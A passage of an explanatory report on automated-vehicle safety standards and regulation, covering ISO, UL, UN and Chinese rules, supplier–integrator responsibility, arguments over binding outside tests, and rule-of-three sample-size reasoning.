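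| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a malfunction | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in December 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Third edition, 2023 |
| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicle cybersecurity | In force since January 2021 |
| UN rules on automated driving | Safety of driverless vehicles | Adopted in June 2026 |
| GB 44721 | China's rules on automated driving | Published in July 2026 |

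The first four are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. ISO 26262 is the oldest and most established, but it would not have covered the central problem at Tempe, where the software did what its engineers had designed it to do. ISO 21448 addresses this kind of hazard. Developers following it sort situations by whether they are known and whether they are dangerous, then reduce the known dangers by design and test for unknown ones. Random driving shrinks the unknown group slowly, as the rule of three shows.

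ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to learned components, including the data used to train them. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Even with this guidance, developers have to rely on testing because, as the National Academies explain, methods for proving mathematically that a model is robust do not scale to large networks.

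UL 4600, from the American safety organisation UL, lists what a safety case for an autonomous product should address. It has no pass mark for driving performance. A company could follow it closely and still have an unsafe vehicle, though it would have had to write down why it believed the vehicle was safe.

UN Regulation 155 is binding in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply it. It requires manufacturers to run a system for managing cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life, deal with risks from suppliers, and test their protections before approval. Its list of example threats concentrates on communication links, software updates and stored data, so it fits the Jeep and Leaf attacks much better than it fits a printed sign that fools a detector.

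The UN forum adopted its new rules on automated driving in two versions because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. Under one agreement, members accept each other's approvals. CTV News reports that the United States, China and Canada belong to the other, which has no mutual recognition. The secretary of the UN working group expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, although UN News had reported that it would take about a month.

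The rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft for the American group of countries, notes that the performance requirements are qualitative, such as the requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests, but the text sets no maximum crash rate. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists system updates, remote assistance and the requirements for safety cases among the subjects for later work, and all three are relevant to the faults seen on the road so far.

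China's standard is more specific. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that it includes standardised test scenarios. The standard becomes mandatory for new vehicle types in July 2027 and for all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, and retesting after changes to check that safety features still work. A manual on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems followed in December 2024. Procurement practices may weaken these rules. Security Boulevard's *Pentagon Grapples With Securing AI as It Moves Toward Autonomous Warfare* (2026) reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the Pentagon increasingly depends on commercial software not designed for military use. He also said that a procurement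 system built for fixed hardware leaves gaps in accountability when such software fails.

### Who must show that the parts work together

Under the UN and EU rules, the manufacturer that applies for approval is responsible. The EU regulation on automated driving, published on EUR-Lex, requires that manufacturer to document that the whole system is free of unreasonable risk. A supplier's certificate for a camera or detector can be part of the evidence, but it can't replace evidence about the combined system.

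ISO 26262 sets out how suppliers and integrators can divide safety work. A supplier that develops a part without a particular vehicle in mind must state what it assumed about the vehicle, and the integrator must check those assumptions against the real one. When companies develop a part jointly, they agree in writing who will do which safety work and what documents they will exchange. The agreement should also cover sharing training data and records of a model's failures.

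If the supplier still refuses to share its data, the integrator remains responsible and has to replace the missing evidence. Testing alone is expensive, because showing that a purchased detector misses fewer than one in 10,000 pedestrians at night would take about 30,000 independent encounters with no misses, repeated after every update. An outside assessor could instead examine the data under a confidentiality agreement and report only the conclusions. The integrator could also add a separate braking function that does not depend on the detector, or keep the vehicle off unlit roads. If none of these options works, the integrator should record the gap in the safety case and choose another supplier.

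A European authority can refuse approval if the evidence is incomplete. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the federal regulator may discover a gap in the evidence only when it investigates a failure. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the UN text as its own regulation.

### For and against binding outside tests

Companies that write their own safety cases have a commercial interest in what they conclude. An outside test would compare every company under the same conditions, which is not currently possible with public data. The IIHS researchers found 50 crashes involving cars from Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, and 10 involving Zoox cars that were serious enough to report to the police. They could not calculate a crash rate for either company because neither had published its mileage. A regulator could also use an outside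 test to check a repair before accepting it, instead of waiting for more incidents.

Opponents argue that developers would tune their software to a fixed set of tests. A robotaxi that passes 50 published scenarios may have learned those 50 and little else. Tests also take time, and delaying an update can leave a known fault on the road. No practical test could establish a low death rate, so a pass might give the public more confidence than the result justifies. Operational design domains also differ, so a test in snow means little for a car that drives only in Phoenix.

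These are good objections to a general driving exam that certifies a vehicle as safe. They are weaker against tests of specific behaviour where nobody disputes the right response, such as stopping for a school bus or staying out of a closed lane. The regulator could keep the exact scenes secret, draw new ones at random for each test, and require a retest only when an update affects that behaviour.

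A regulator can use the rule of three to work out how many trials such a test needs. If a car made no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen approaches to a stopped school bus, varying in light, angle and traffic, the regulator could conclude that it fails in fewer than about 1 per cent of them. A fleet that met 50,000 stopped buses a year could still commit up to 500 violations. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 approaches, most of which would have to be simulated. The regulator would then have to repeat a sample on a real track to check the simulator's accuracy.
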